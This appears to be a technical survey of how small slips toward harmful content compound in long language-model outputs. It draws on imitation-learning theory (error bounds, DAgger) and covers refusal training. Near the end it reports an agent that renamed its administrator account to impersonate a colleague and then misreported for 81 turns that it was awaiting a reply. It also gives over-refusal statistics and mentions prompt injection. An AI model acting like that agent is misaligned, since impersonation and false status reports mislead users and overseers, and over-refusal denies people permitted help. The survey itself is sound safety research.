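# How small deviations compound into unsafe completions in long language-model outputs

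## Generating text one token at a time, and what counts as an unsafe completion

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and the models usually do so when the request is plainly harmful and the reply is short. In a long output, a small slip toward harmful content may make another slip more likely, because the model processes everything it has written so far before it produces each token. Researchers in imitation learning, the field that studies how a machine can copy an expert's behavior from examples, have worked on this kind of error growth since at least 2010, mostly for control tasks such as driving. Whether their results apply to refusals depends on how language models generate text and how developers train them.

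### Tokens, prefixes and policies

A model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 152,000 for an open-weight model from the company Reflection. Given a piece of text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. The loop ends when the software draws a special end-of-sequence token or the output reaches a length limit. The ordinary loop never deletes a token, so even if the model corrects a bad sentence, that sentence stays in the input.

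The prefix is everything the model conditions on at a given step: the prompt and the output so far. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that gives a probability to each next token for each prefix. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x as a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

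Every factor after the first depends on the tokens before it, so changing y₁ can change all the later factors. This is how one slip within a response could cause another.

Han and Hu also model this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choices made in sequence. The state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and appending that token produces the next state. The end-of-sequence token leads to a final state, where generation ends. Any reward arrives only there, for the response as a whole, so the reward by itself does not show which token went wrong. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that a policy's behavior in this framing has two parts, which prefixes it tends to reach and which tokens it favors once there. A model can behave very well on the prefixes it usually reaches and badly on others.

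### A mild example

Suppose a user asks how car thieves operate. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), OpenAI's policy for such questions permits a broad overview of commonly known methods. It forbids "meaningful facilitation", which means responses that would materially lower the barrier to harm, for instance by giving step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting help.

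The response begins appropriately, mentioning keys left in the ignition and thieves who relay the signal from a key fob, and recommending a steering lock. Then one sentence names a particular car model and its weak part. That sentence may do little harm by itself, but the prefix now reads somewhat less like crime-prevention advice and somewhat more like a technical guide, and a technical guide is most likely to continue with more technical detail. The next sentence names a tool, and the one after that explains how to use it.

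The sentence about the weak part is a deviation, meaning a step that the safe reference behavior would not have included, whether or not the step itself is harmful. The finished text is an unsafe completion, meaning a response (or a series of actions, for models that act) that contains something the policy prohibits. An unsafe completion requires at least one deviation, but a response can deviate and still end up safe, as this one could have by going straight back to steering locks.

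Suppose a response has twenty sentences, and each has a 2% chance of being too specific as long as all the earlier ones were fine. If earlier slips make no difference, the expected number of over-specific sentences is 0.4. If instead every sentence after the first slip has a 50% chance of being another, the expected number is about 2.0. The chance of at least one slip is 33% in both cases, so a test that only counts how many responses contain a violation would miss the difference, even though the second case averages five times as many over-specific sentences.

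### How developers teach refusals

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect prompts and the responses they want, then adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability of each token in the wanted response, given the prompt and the response's preceding tokens. For safety, some of the pairs match a harmful prompt with a refusal. A small share of these pairs can have a large effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites experiments by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up around 5% of the examples and the model then responded safely to around 95% of toxic prompts. Reflection trained a separate safety model for Beam and later merged its behavior into the released one, and safety examples were 1.6% of that model's supervised data.

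Direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training, takes a prompt with two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and shifts the model's probabilities toward the chosen one and away from the rejected one. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that DPO does this without the separately trained reward model that older preference methods relied on. For a harmful prompt, the chosen response could be a refusal and the rejected one a compliant answer. In the general-purpose recipe for the open model OLMo 2, the candidate responses came from 20 other models and earlier versions of OLMo 2. GPT-4o scored them, and the highest scorer became the chosen response. The label covers the whole response, so if a rejected answer was fine for forty tokens and then went wrong, the pair does not show where. The supervised stage typically uses many more examples than the preference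 stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs in the recipe for the successor model, OLMo 3.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained generates responses, and a judge, often another language model, scores each one. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. At OpenAI, Yuan and colleagues multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so a response with a severe violation scored zero however helpful it was. Reflection used a simpler rule for Beam. A response to a harmful request passed if it refused or redirected the conversation, and a response to a harmless request passed if it answered. Compared with the supervised version, reinforcement learning raised refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms, but it also lowered compliance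 with harmless ones by 10.5%. The later merging step partly reversed both changes.

Over-refusal means refusing a permitted request, and a low rate of harmful answers means little unless the over-refusal rate is also known. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on harmful requests in 60 languages and on harmless requests with nearly the same wording. The model gave unsafe help on 0.4% of the translated harmful requests and refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. The refusal rate may be too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

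*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model at successive stages of training on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. Before supervised fine-tuning, 39.0% of the model's final answers were unsafe. Afterward, 3.0% were. The rate rose after DPO and was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. Each stage also trained the model for much besides safety, so the rise is weak evidence against DPO itself. Nearly all of the reduction in this model came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage to which imitation-learning theory applies most directly.

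### Refusal training as behavior cloning

Behavior cloning is supervised training to predict an expert's next action in the states that the expert visited. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define the version in common use as follows. Take n recorded runs by the expert, each H steps long (H is the horizon), and find the policy that minimizes

Σᵢ Σₕ log( 1 / π(aₕ | xₕ) ),

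where i counts the runs, h counts the steps, and aₕ is the action the expert took in state xₕ. Now read "prefix" for state, "token" for action and "length of the response" for H. The expression becomes the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning, −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over the training responses. So supervised refusal training is behavior cloning by definition, and no analogy is involved. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) classes a model's initial training on large bodies of text the same way.

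The expert can also be a model with better instructions, whose responses are filtered before training. For Beam, Reflection gave a model the written safety policy along with each request and sampled several responses with their reasoning. A judge model removed those that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. Reflection then trained the safety model on these responses without the policy in its prompt.

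The source of the training prefixes matters for long outputs. In behavior cloning, the model trains only on prefixes the expert wrote, but in use it has to continue from prefixes it wrote itself. Foster and colleagues describe the classic concern that a small early departure can take the learner into states where it imitates less accurately, so that in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the horizon. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same limitation in practical terms, explaining that fine-tuning teaches a model to copy the expert's path but not what to do in a situation that no example matches.

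In the car-theft case, the training data would contain good overviews and polite refusals, but probably no answer that names a car's weak part and then declines to go further. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) observe in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that people do not naturally write such examples. They add that reinforcement learning does not automatically supply them. It trains on the model's own responses, and a model that already opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal will hardly ever produce the bad opening it would need to practice recovering from.

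Zhao and colleagues sort training methods by whether their data come from states that the current model reaches itself (on-policy) or were produced by something else (off-policy). Supervised fine-tuning and ordinary DPO are off-policy, and reinforcement learning is mostly on-policy. Off-policy data can still include bad prefixes if developers put them there. For example, some of Beam's supervised examples were conversations whose earlier turns contained a violation, and the model was trained only on the final turn, which refused to go further.

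### Reasoning traces and agents

Many current models write a reasoning trace, a stretch of working text, before the final answer. The same loop generates both, so the whole trace is in the prefix when the answer begins. The trace complicates the definition of an unsafe completion, because it can contain harmful details even when the answer is a refusal. Latif and colleagues distinguish three measures: whether the final answer is unsafe, whether either the trace or the answer is unsafe when judged separately, and whether the complete output is unsafe when judged as one text. The stricter measures seem right for a model that anyone can download, because its trace is visible like any other output. Companies that serve a model over the internet usually hide the trace.

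Some outputs contain no answer, for example because the model reached its length limit while still reasoning. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, gave a recorded answer to only 63.8% of the requests in one of the test sets that Latif and colleagues used, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7%, even though the model had not refused any more requests.

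An agent is a model connected to tools. Some of its tokens form a command, such as a web search, an edit to a file or an email. The surrounding software carries out the command and appends the result to the prefix. Outside text therefore enters the prefix between the model's own tokens, and an attacker may have planted instructions in it (prompt injection). A prohibited action makes the whole run unsafe even if the agent's closing message is harmless.

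### Tokens, turns and actions

"Long" can describe a response, a conversation or an agent run. A response's length is measured in tokens, and in Reflection's biology tests a single call to a model could produce up to 65,536 of them. A conversation's length is measured in turns, each consisting of a user's message and the reply, and an agent run's length is measured in actions. The same interaction can easily be long by one measure and short by another. For example, a programming agent might handle one user request with two hundred actions and a million tokens, while a chat of thirty turns might fit into a few thousand tokens.

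An error rate means little without its unit, such as a token or an action. Suppose each step has a constant one in 10,000 chance of producing the first deviation. If a step is a token, a 500-token answer has about a 5% chance of containing a deviation, and a 65,536-token output is almost certain to contain one. If a step is an action, a run of 200 actions has about a 2% chance. Averages can also hide the effect of length. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that the model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but this figure is averaged across conversation turns and kinds of harm, so it cannot show whether the model does worse on the tenth turn than on the first.

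The opportunities to recover also differ. Within a response, only the model's own tokens can correct a deviation. Between turns, the user may object or push further, and between actions, a tool may return an error that interrupts the plan. A retraction is also less useful for an agent, since it can't undo an action such as sending an email.

In each of these units, the worry about long outputs comes down to three questions: whether a deviation makes further deviations more likely, how total harm grows with length, and whether training can make a model more likely to return to safe behavior after leaving it. A "yes" to the first question does not settle the other two.

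## Why errors can grow with the square of length, and how recovery prevents it

How fast total harm grows with output length depends on what a model does after its first deviation. Suppose a learner copies an expert and picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. If each mistake did one unit of harm and had no further effects, the total over T steps would be about Tε. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the total can grow with T² instead, because a mistake changes the states in which the learner has to act next. With Geoffrey Gordon, they then proved that harm grows at most linearly with T if the learner makes few errors in the states it reaches itself and an expert could recover from any single mistake with little further harm.

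### The quadratic bound

Let the expert π* pick exactly one action in each state, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Write J(π) for the expected total cost of following policy π for T steps. Let εₜ be the chance that the learner π̂ disagrees with the expert at step t, in a state that the expert has reached by its own actions. The error rate ε is the average of εₜ over the T steps. Then

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

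For refusals, the expert is the safe reference behavior, and the cost could be 1 for each unsafe token.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the bound through the learner's first mistake, an idea that gives a short proof. In the proof, the learner and the expert start in the same state, and any randomness in the environment turns out the same way for both.

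1. Until they first disagree, the two have taken the same actions and so have visited the same states.
2. The first disagreement can fall at step t only if the learner disagrees with the expert in the state the expert has reached by then. The chance of this is εₜ, so the first disagreement falls at step t with probability at most εₜ.
3. From step t onward there are T − t + 1 steps, and on each of them the learner can pay at most 1 more than the expert.
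4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Σ εₜ(T − t + 1), which is at most T × Σ εₜ = T × Tε = T²ε.

Only the third line is pessimistic. It allows for a learner that gets nothing right after its first mistake. Expert demonstrations give no reason to assume better, because a competent expert rarely visits the states that follow a mistake. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes how this happens in driving. The learner steers a little differently from the human driver, the car leaves the middle of the road, and the camera image no longer looks like most of the training images. This makes another error more likely, and that error takes the car closer to the edge, where training images are even rarer.

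If the errors are spread evenly over the steps, the sum in the fourth line is εT(T + 1)/2, about half of the bound. The full T²ε requires all the error to come at the start. In Ross and Bagnell's example, the cost is the same as if the learner went wrong at the first step with probability εT and then incurred a cost of 1 on every step. Its error rate on the expert's states is still ε, because that rate is an average over all T steps.

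This example shows how badly a policy with error rate ε can do, but not that behavior cloning would produce such a policy. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning can solve the problem perfectly from a single demonstration. They also proved that for any learner that has seen N expert runs, there is some problem on which its extra loss is at least of order |S|T²/N, where |S| is the number of possible states. A language model has far more possible prefixes than any dataset could cover, so the formula gives no useful number for refusals. The reasoning behind it still applies, however. In a state unlike anything in the demonstrations, a learner with no further assumptions can only guess.

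T²ε is a worst case, not a forecast. Also, ε is the rate of wrong actions, but next-token training minimizes log loss, for which the theory gives different results.

### A predictor that copies its own mistakes

An example by Kääriäinen from 2006 is closer to text generation, because the learner's last output is its next input. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result. A predictor that errs at rate ε when it receives the correct previous output can make, on average,

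T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2

mistakes over T steps when it has to work from its own outputs.

A simple copying task leads to exactly this formula. Let the correct sequence be a string of zeros, and let the predictor repeat the previous digit, except that with probability ε it switches to the other one. In training the previous digit is always a correct zero, so the predictor is wrong in a fraction ε of cases. When it runs on its own outputs, one accidental switch to 1 produces a string of ones, which lasts until another accident switches it back. The chance pₜ that step t is wrong follows

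pₜ = (1 − ε)pₜ₋₁ + ε(1 − pₜ₋₁), with p₀ = 0,

which gives pₜ = [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵗ]/2. Adding this up over T steps gives the formula.

With ε = 0.0001 and T = 2,000, the predictor makes about 176 mistakes on average. If someone corrected the previous digit before every step, it would make an average of 0.2. As long as Tε is small, the number of mistakes grows roughly as T²ε/2. In very long sequences, the number grows linearly because pₜ levels off at one half.

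The predictor copies as well after the accident as before it, but it stays wrong because it continues whatever is in its input. A language model that continues a technical guide in the same style would make the same kind of error.

### The linear bound

The second theorem uses a different error rate. Let ε now be the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert in the states that *the learner* reaches. The theorem also needs a measure of how expensive one mistake is. Suppose the learner takes a single wrong action and the expert controls every step after it. The recoverability u is the largest extra cost, from the wrong action onward, that this can cause in any state the learner reaches. A small u means that mistakes are easy to repair. Ross and colleagues prove that

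J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

For the proof, let Jₜ be the expected cost when the learner acts for the first t of T steps and the expert acts for the rest. Then J₀ is the expert's cost and J_T is the learner's, so the learner's extra cost is the sum of the T differences Jₜ − Jₜ₋₁.

Each such difference is between two runs in which the learner controls the steps before t and the expert controls the steps after t. At step t, the learner acts in one run and the expert in the other. The difference is zero if they choose the same action and, by the definition of u, at most u if they don't. The probability that they disagree at a step averages ε over the T steps, so the T differences add up to at most uTε.

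If a mistake can ruin every later step, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound is linear in T. When the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1.

A learner that cannot recover from its first mistake may have a tiny error rate on the expert's states and a large one on its own. The linear bound is therefore useful only with a training method that lowers the error rate on the learner's own states.

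### DAgger, line by line

One solution is to train a separate policy for every step. The first k − 1 policies act, a teacher takes over at step k, and the k-th policy learns from what the teacher does there. Each policy therefore trains on the kind of states it will later act in. Bagnell calls this a simple fix for short tasks, but nobody could train thousands of policies in sequence for a long one. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, gets a similar effect with a single policy.

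1. Start with an empty dataset D.
2. Choose any initial policy π̂₁. The choice usually makes no difference, because in the usual setup the expert does all the acting in the first round.
3. Repeat lines 4 to 8 for rounds i = 1 to N.
4. Set the acting policy to πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. This means that at each step the expert acts with probability βᵢ and the learner acts otherwise. The average of the βᵢ has to approach zero. In the simplest version, which often works best, β₁ is 1 and all later values are 0.
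5. Run πᵢ for T steps, several times, and record the states it visits. From the second round on, these include states that the learner reached through its own mistakes.
6. Ask the expert what it would do in each recorded state s, and store the pair (s, π*(s)). The expert's answer becomes a training label and doesn't change the run.
7. Add the new pairs to D and keep all the old ones, so that the next policy doesn't forget earlier situations.
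8. Train the next policy π̂ᵢ₊₁ on the whole of D with ordinary supervised learning.
9. After N rounds, return whichever policy does best in validation. It need not be the last one.

Lines 5 and 6 differ from behavior cloning. The learner's actions determine which states are collected and the expert labels them, so the dataset includes examples of how to recover from the mistakes this learner makes.

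The guarantee compares DAgger with the best single policy in hindsight. Let ε_N be that policy's average error over all the states produced in the N rounds. If N is roughly proportional to T, at least one of DAgger's policies has an error on its own states of at most ε_N plus a term of order 1/T. The argument relies on no regret, which means that the average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy. Each policy is scored on the states it produced (apart from steps on which the expert acted), so a low average implies that at least one policy had a low error on its own states. With the linear bound, the extra cost is at most uTε_N plus a constant after roughly uT rounds.

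The proof needs a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have, although Bagnell reports that DAgger often works well without it. DAgger also needs ε_N to be low. If no available policy can copy the expert in the states that follow a mistake, asking the expert for more labels won't help.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a track where the kart can fall off at any point. A linear controller learned from a human's steering, with about 1,000 examples per round. Plain supervised learning did not improve with more data because the human's laps were all very similar. According to Bagnell, the supervised controller fell off about three or four times per lap. The DAgger controller almost never fell off after 5 rounds of training and never did after 15.

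In *Super Mario Bros.* the supervised controller often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the demonstrations rarely showed what to do right next to one. DAgger learned to get unstuck because the expert labeled the states where its own runs got stuck. The refusal data described earlier have a gap similar to the one in the expert's demonstrations.

More recent measurements support this account, at least for control tasks and agents. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) measured cost per step, adjusted for how accurately each policy predicted the expert's actions, and found that it rose strongly with length for behavior cloning and less for DAgger. The suggested explanation is recoverability. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used DAgger to train programming agents, with the whole interaction history as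 the state and a stronger model as the expert. Their 8-billion-parameter agent solved 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, 3.6 percentage points more than the best alternative training method. Developers have also begun to use DAgger-like loops in safety training.

Even with an expert always available, DAgger can't avoid T² growth in the worst case, because the lower bound by Rajaraman and colleagues also covers learners that can query the expert during their own runs. This is compatible with the linear bound, since u is itself proportional to T in the worst case.

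DAgger also treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert goes straight, which is easy to imitate, so DAgger may learn to drive off the cliff. Their alternative, AggreVaTe, has the learner try an action, lets the expert finish the run, and records the total cost from that point. The learner then trains to choose actions with a low total cost. AggreVaTe seems better suited to safety training, since DAgger could count a clumsy phrase and the first line of a weapon recipe as one disagreement each.

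### Harm counted by the token or by the completion

Whether the quadratic bound is a concern for refusals depends on how harm adds up. If every unsafe token counts as one unit of harm, a long unsafe stretch is worse than a short one, and the total can grow as T².

Often the harm happens only once. If a response reveals a password, the next five hundred tokens about the password add little. So let one unsafe completion cost 1 in all, however long the unsafe part is. An unsafe completion requires at least one deviation, and the first deviation falls at step t with probability at most εₜ. Adding up these probabilities gives

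P(unsafe completion) ≤ Σ εₜ = Tε.

This is linear in T, whatever the model does after the first deviation. The result needs no assumption about recovery at all.

A two-state chain gives a numerical example of the difference. In the safe state, each token has probability ε = 0.0001 of being unsafe, and an unsafe token moves the model to the deviated state. At each step in that state, the model returns to the safe state with probability ρ and otherwise writes another unsafe token.

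| Length T | Chance of at least one deviation | Expected unsafe tokens, ρ = 0 | Expected unsafe tokens, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 48 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 18.1% | 187 | 4.0 |
| 4,000 | 33.0% | 703 | 7.9 |

At 2,000 tokens the chance of at least one deviation is about 18% in both versions, because ρ has no effect until a deviation has happened. The expected number of unsafe tokens is 187 without return and 4 with return. Doubling the length to 4,000 tokens multiplies the expected number by almost 3.8 without return, but only doubles it with return.

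A response has about Tε = 0.2 deviations, and each lasts 1/ρ = 20 tokens on average, so the expected total is Tε/ρ = 4 tokens. Bagnell similarly suggests reading T in the quadratic bound as the length of time over which one mistake can spread. Here that would be roughly 20 tokens, even in an output of several thousand.

Many real cases, such as the car-theft example, fall between the two ways of counting. Suppose a response becomes an unsafe completion only if the model stays in the deviated state for at least 20 tokens in a row. Over 2,000 tokens, the chance of this is about 18% if the model never recovers and about 7% with ρ = 0.05. Both figures are below the linear bound of 20%, so compounding hasn't made the growth quadratic. Recovery still prevents more than half of the unsafe completions because it can end a small deviation before it becomes harmful.

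Anyone who claims that risk grows with the square of length should therefore specify whether they count harm per token or once per output. Counting per token seems reasonable for a long manual in which each further step gives more help, or for an agent that does new damage with each action. Counting once is more natural for a single dangerous fact, where the main way to reduce risk is to make the first deviation rarer.

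### What an expert could repair and what the model does

The recoverability u and the return probability ρ are easy to confuse because both concern what happens after a mistake. ρ describes the model, while u describes the situation and the expert, so two models that reach the same states would have the same u.

In text generation, an expert who takes over can end the response or decline to continue at any prefix, however bad the text so far. If every unsafe token costs 1, then u is 1, because the wrong token is the only cost the expert cannot avoid. This is true even in the version of the chain in which the model never returns. That model's error rate is 0.01% on safe prefixes but about 9.4% on the prefixes it actually reaches, because it spends so much time in the deviated state. The linear bound is then 1 × 2,000 × 0.094, or about 187 unsafe tokens, which matches the number the model actually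 produces. A small u means only that training could in principle teach the model to recover.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) provides some evidence on this from imitation-trained policies that commit to several actions at a time. The experiments inserted an error into one action and tracked the resulting deviation. Letting the policy replan from its new situation often stopped the deviation from growing, but rarely made it shrink reliably. The paper recommends training recovery explicitly, because standard imitation learning does not reliably produce it.

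An expert who stops a response also can't take back what the user has already read. With a one-off cost, the full unit of cost is incurred as soon as the harmful part appears. For agents, u can be much larger than 1, because some actions cause further costs that no later action can undo. For example, an expert who takes over after an agent has deleted the only copy of a database can't restore the data.

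Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own administrator account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An expert who took over could have written to the right person at any time, so most of the waiting was avoidable. But resetting the agent's memory would have left the account with the wrong name. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) finds that cleaning the history in such cases can make things worse, because it removes the agent's record of an error that is still there.

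Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 35 of them, restoring the agent's state to just before the original fault would have been enough. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would probably have followed again. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the problem. These results can't be used to estimate the return probability ρ, because the sample excluded runs in which an agent recovered and succeeded. Estimating ρ requires selecting runs by whether a deviation occurred, regardless of outcome.

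Developers can raise ρ through training. They can also lower u without changing the model, for example by requiring confirmation before irreversible actions or adding a delay before an email is sent.

### A test for compounding

The hazard at a given step is the chance that the step is unsafe, given that no earlier step was. We can test for compounding by comparing the hazard after a small deviation with the hazard at the same step without one. If the hazard is higher after the deviation, the deviation has made later unsafe steps more likely. The deviation must not itself be unsafe, because the hazard is defined only up to the first unsafe step.

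A researcher could make two versions of one partial response to a request, inserting a small deviation in one and a harmless passage of equal length in the other. The researcher would then have the model continue each version many times and record how soon the first unsafe step appears. Using the same request matters because naturally occurring deviations are probably more common on difficult requests, which would also have more unsafe steps later. The harmless passage is needed because any inserted text might disturb the model a little.

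A failure rate that rises with length does not pass this test. In the two-state chain, the chance of at least one deviation rises from 18% at 2,000 tokens to 33% at 4,000, although the hazard is the same at every safe step. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed this constant-hazard model for agents' success on long tasks. If each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need, carries the same chance of failure, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, like the number of undecayed atoms in a radioactive sample. Longer tasks then fail more often even if no error leads to another.

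The shape of the curve doesn't show whether the hazard changes within a response either, because the curve mixes tasks or requests of different difficulty. Suppose half of all requests have a constant hazard of 0.1% per token and the other half 0.001%. At the first token, the average hazard is about 0.05%. After 2,000 tokens, most responses to the risky requests have already failed, and the average hazard among the remaining responses is about 0.013%. The model appears to become safer as the response gets longer, although the hazard stayed constant for every request. The same effect could hide a real rise within each response.

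Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that for the curves analysts usually fit to agents' success rates, no amount of data with one run per task can rule out a hazard that rises within tasks. Repeated runs of the same task give more information. If each task has its own constant hazard, the chance that two runs of length t both succeed equals the chance that one run of length 2t succeeds. If the hazard rises during a task, the chance that both shorter runs succeed is higher than the chance that the longer run does.

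In one release of data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, all five frontier models showed the second pattern when Zhao compared runs from different batches. In another release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The pattern could also appear because human time is a poor measure of how difficult a task is for an AI. Zhao concludes that deciding between the two explanations requires experiments on the same task at several lengths.

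Experiments that insert errors come closest to testing this directly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) placed different numbers of mistakes in a model's history and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Because the turn was fixed, length alone could not explain the differences. Accuracy fell as the share of mistakes rose, including in larger models, but it stayed stable in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. These were ordinary task errors, and a model may well respond differently to a harmful sentence in its own output, since safety training discourages it from continuing harmful text but not from continuing after a wrong answer.

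## Whether next-token training must compound errors

The T²ε bound applies to every policy with a given error rate, including policies that ordinary training would never produce, so it does not settle whether next-token training itself makes a language model's errors get worse with length. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that it must. Later theory shows that it need not, as long as some model in the trained family can match the expert and the prompts in use resemble those in training. The second condition fails whenever an attacker chooses the prompt.

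### LeCun's formula

In a talk titled *Do Large Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, LeCun supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ,

which falls exponentially with length. With e = 0.001 it is 37% at 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% at 10,000. LeCun presented this as a basic flaw of models that write one token at a time.

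The hazard here is constant, as in Ord's model of agents, and no error makes another more likely.

The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Suppose the average error rate is still 0.001, but all the errors fall on one prompt in ten, where the rate is 0.01. About 90% of 1,000-token answers then have no errors, compared with 37% under LeCun's assumption.

LeCun's argument also assumes that the model never returns from an error. In the two-state chain with ε = 0.0001 and a return probability of 0.05, about 63% of 10,000-token outputs deviate at some point, but the chance of being in the deviated state at any given token levels off at about 0.2%. A model that returns from an error can correct an arithmetic slip. It can't undo a one-off harm, so LeCun's assumption is reasonable for such harms.

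The argument's remaining assumption is that e does not depend on the length of the responses in training. If training on responses of length H reduced e to c/H for some constant c, the chance of an error-free response would be (1 − c/H)^H. This is close to exp(−c) for any large H, so accuracy would no longer fall with length.

Before LeCun's talk, researchers had already studied the mismatch between the prefixes a model sees in training and those it generates itself, which they called exposure bias. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) measured it by treating text generation as imitation learning. They found that errors accumulated as a model continued from its own text, and that this accumulation was associated with worse writing. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, didn't capture the problem because evaluators compute it on prefixes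 that people wrote. The models were far weaker than current ones, so the result mainly shows that errors can accumulate this way and that a good test loss doesn't rule it out.

### What log loss guarantees for a whole response

Foster and colleagues analyzed behavior cloning with log loss, the objective of supervised fine-tuning. The log of a product is the sum of the logs, so adding up the loss over all the tokens of a response gives minus the log-probability of the whole response. Training therefore looks for the policy under which the complete training responses are most probable. Standard results about this method, maximum likelihood, give

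D²(P̂, P*) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. The symbols mean the following.

- Π is the set of policies that training could return, and |Π| is their number. The expert's policy has to be one of them.
- n is the number of training responses. (In LeCun's formula it was the length.)
- δ is the accepted chance that the training sample is unrepresentative and the bound fails.
- P* is the probability distribution over prompts and complete responses when the expert writes the responses, and P̂ is the same for the trained model.
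- D² is the squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√P̂(y) − √P*(y))², where y runs over all pairs of a prompt and a response. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no pair in common.

The length H does not appear in the bound.

If the expert never writes an unsafe completion, the model's total chance of writing one is at most D². This is because P*(y) is zero for every unsafe y, so each such y contributes exactly P̂(y) to the sum, and the other terms can't be negative. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 training responses and δ = 0.01, that chance is at most 0.37%, regardless of response length.

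The bound is too loose to give a useful number for real models. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each is one of up to 2^(112 billion) possible models, so the right-hand side would drop below 1 only after about 155 billion training responses. Finer ways of measuring the size of Π give smaller numbers, but the result is best read as describing how error scales with length.

The bound can also grow with length through |Π|. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, applies the same parameters at every position, so the set of policies need not grow with H. If each position had its own parameters, log |Π| and the bound would grow in proportion to H. They also grow if longer tasks need a more complicated expert.

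### Why counting mistakes gives a worse bound

The classical analysis starts from ε, the fraction of steps on which the learner disagrees with the expert. Foster and colleagues note that the best general guarantee for ε is of order log |Π|/n, even when Π contains only two policies. Longer responses contain more tokens, but those tokens depend on each other and may add little evidence.

The chance that a response contains any mistake can then be as high as H times ε. An error rate of 0.1% in 1,000-token responses could mean one wrong token in every response, or one response in a thousand that is wrong throughout. Log loss avoids this factor of H because it bounds the error of whole responses directly.

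Switching from the expert's prefixes to the learner's own does not increase the chance of a disagreement either, provided the expert always picks the same token in the same state. As in the proof of the quadratic bound, the two match until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whether the expert or the learner writes the prefixes. This chance is at most 4D². If R is the most harm a single response can do, the learner's expected extra harm is at most 4R × D². For harm that counts once per response, R is 1 and length does not affect the bound. If every unsafe token counts, R is H and the bound grows linearly with length. Ordinary behavior cloning thus achieves the linear growth that earlier theory guaranteed only for methods that query the expert during training.

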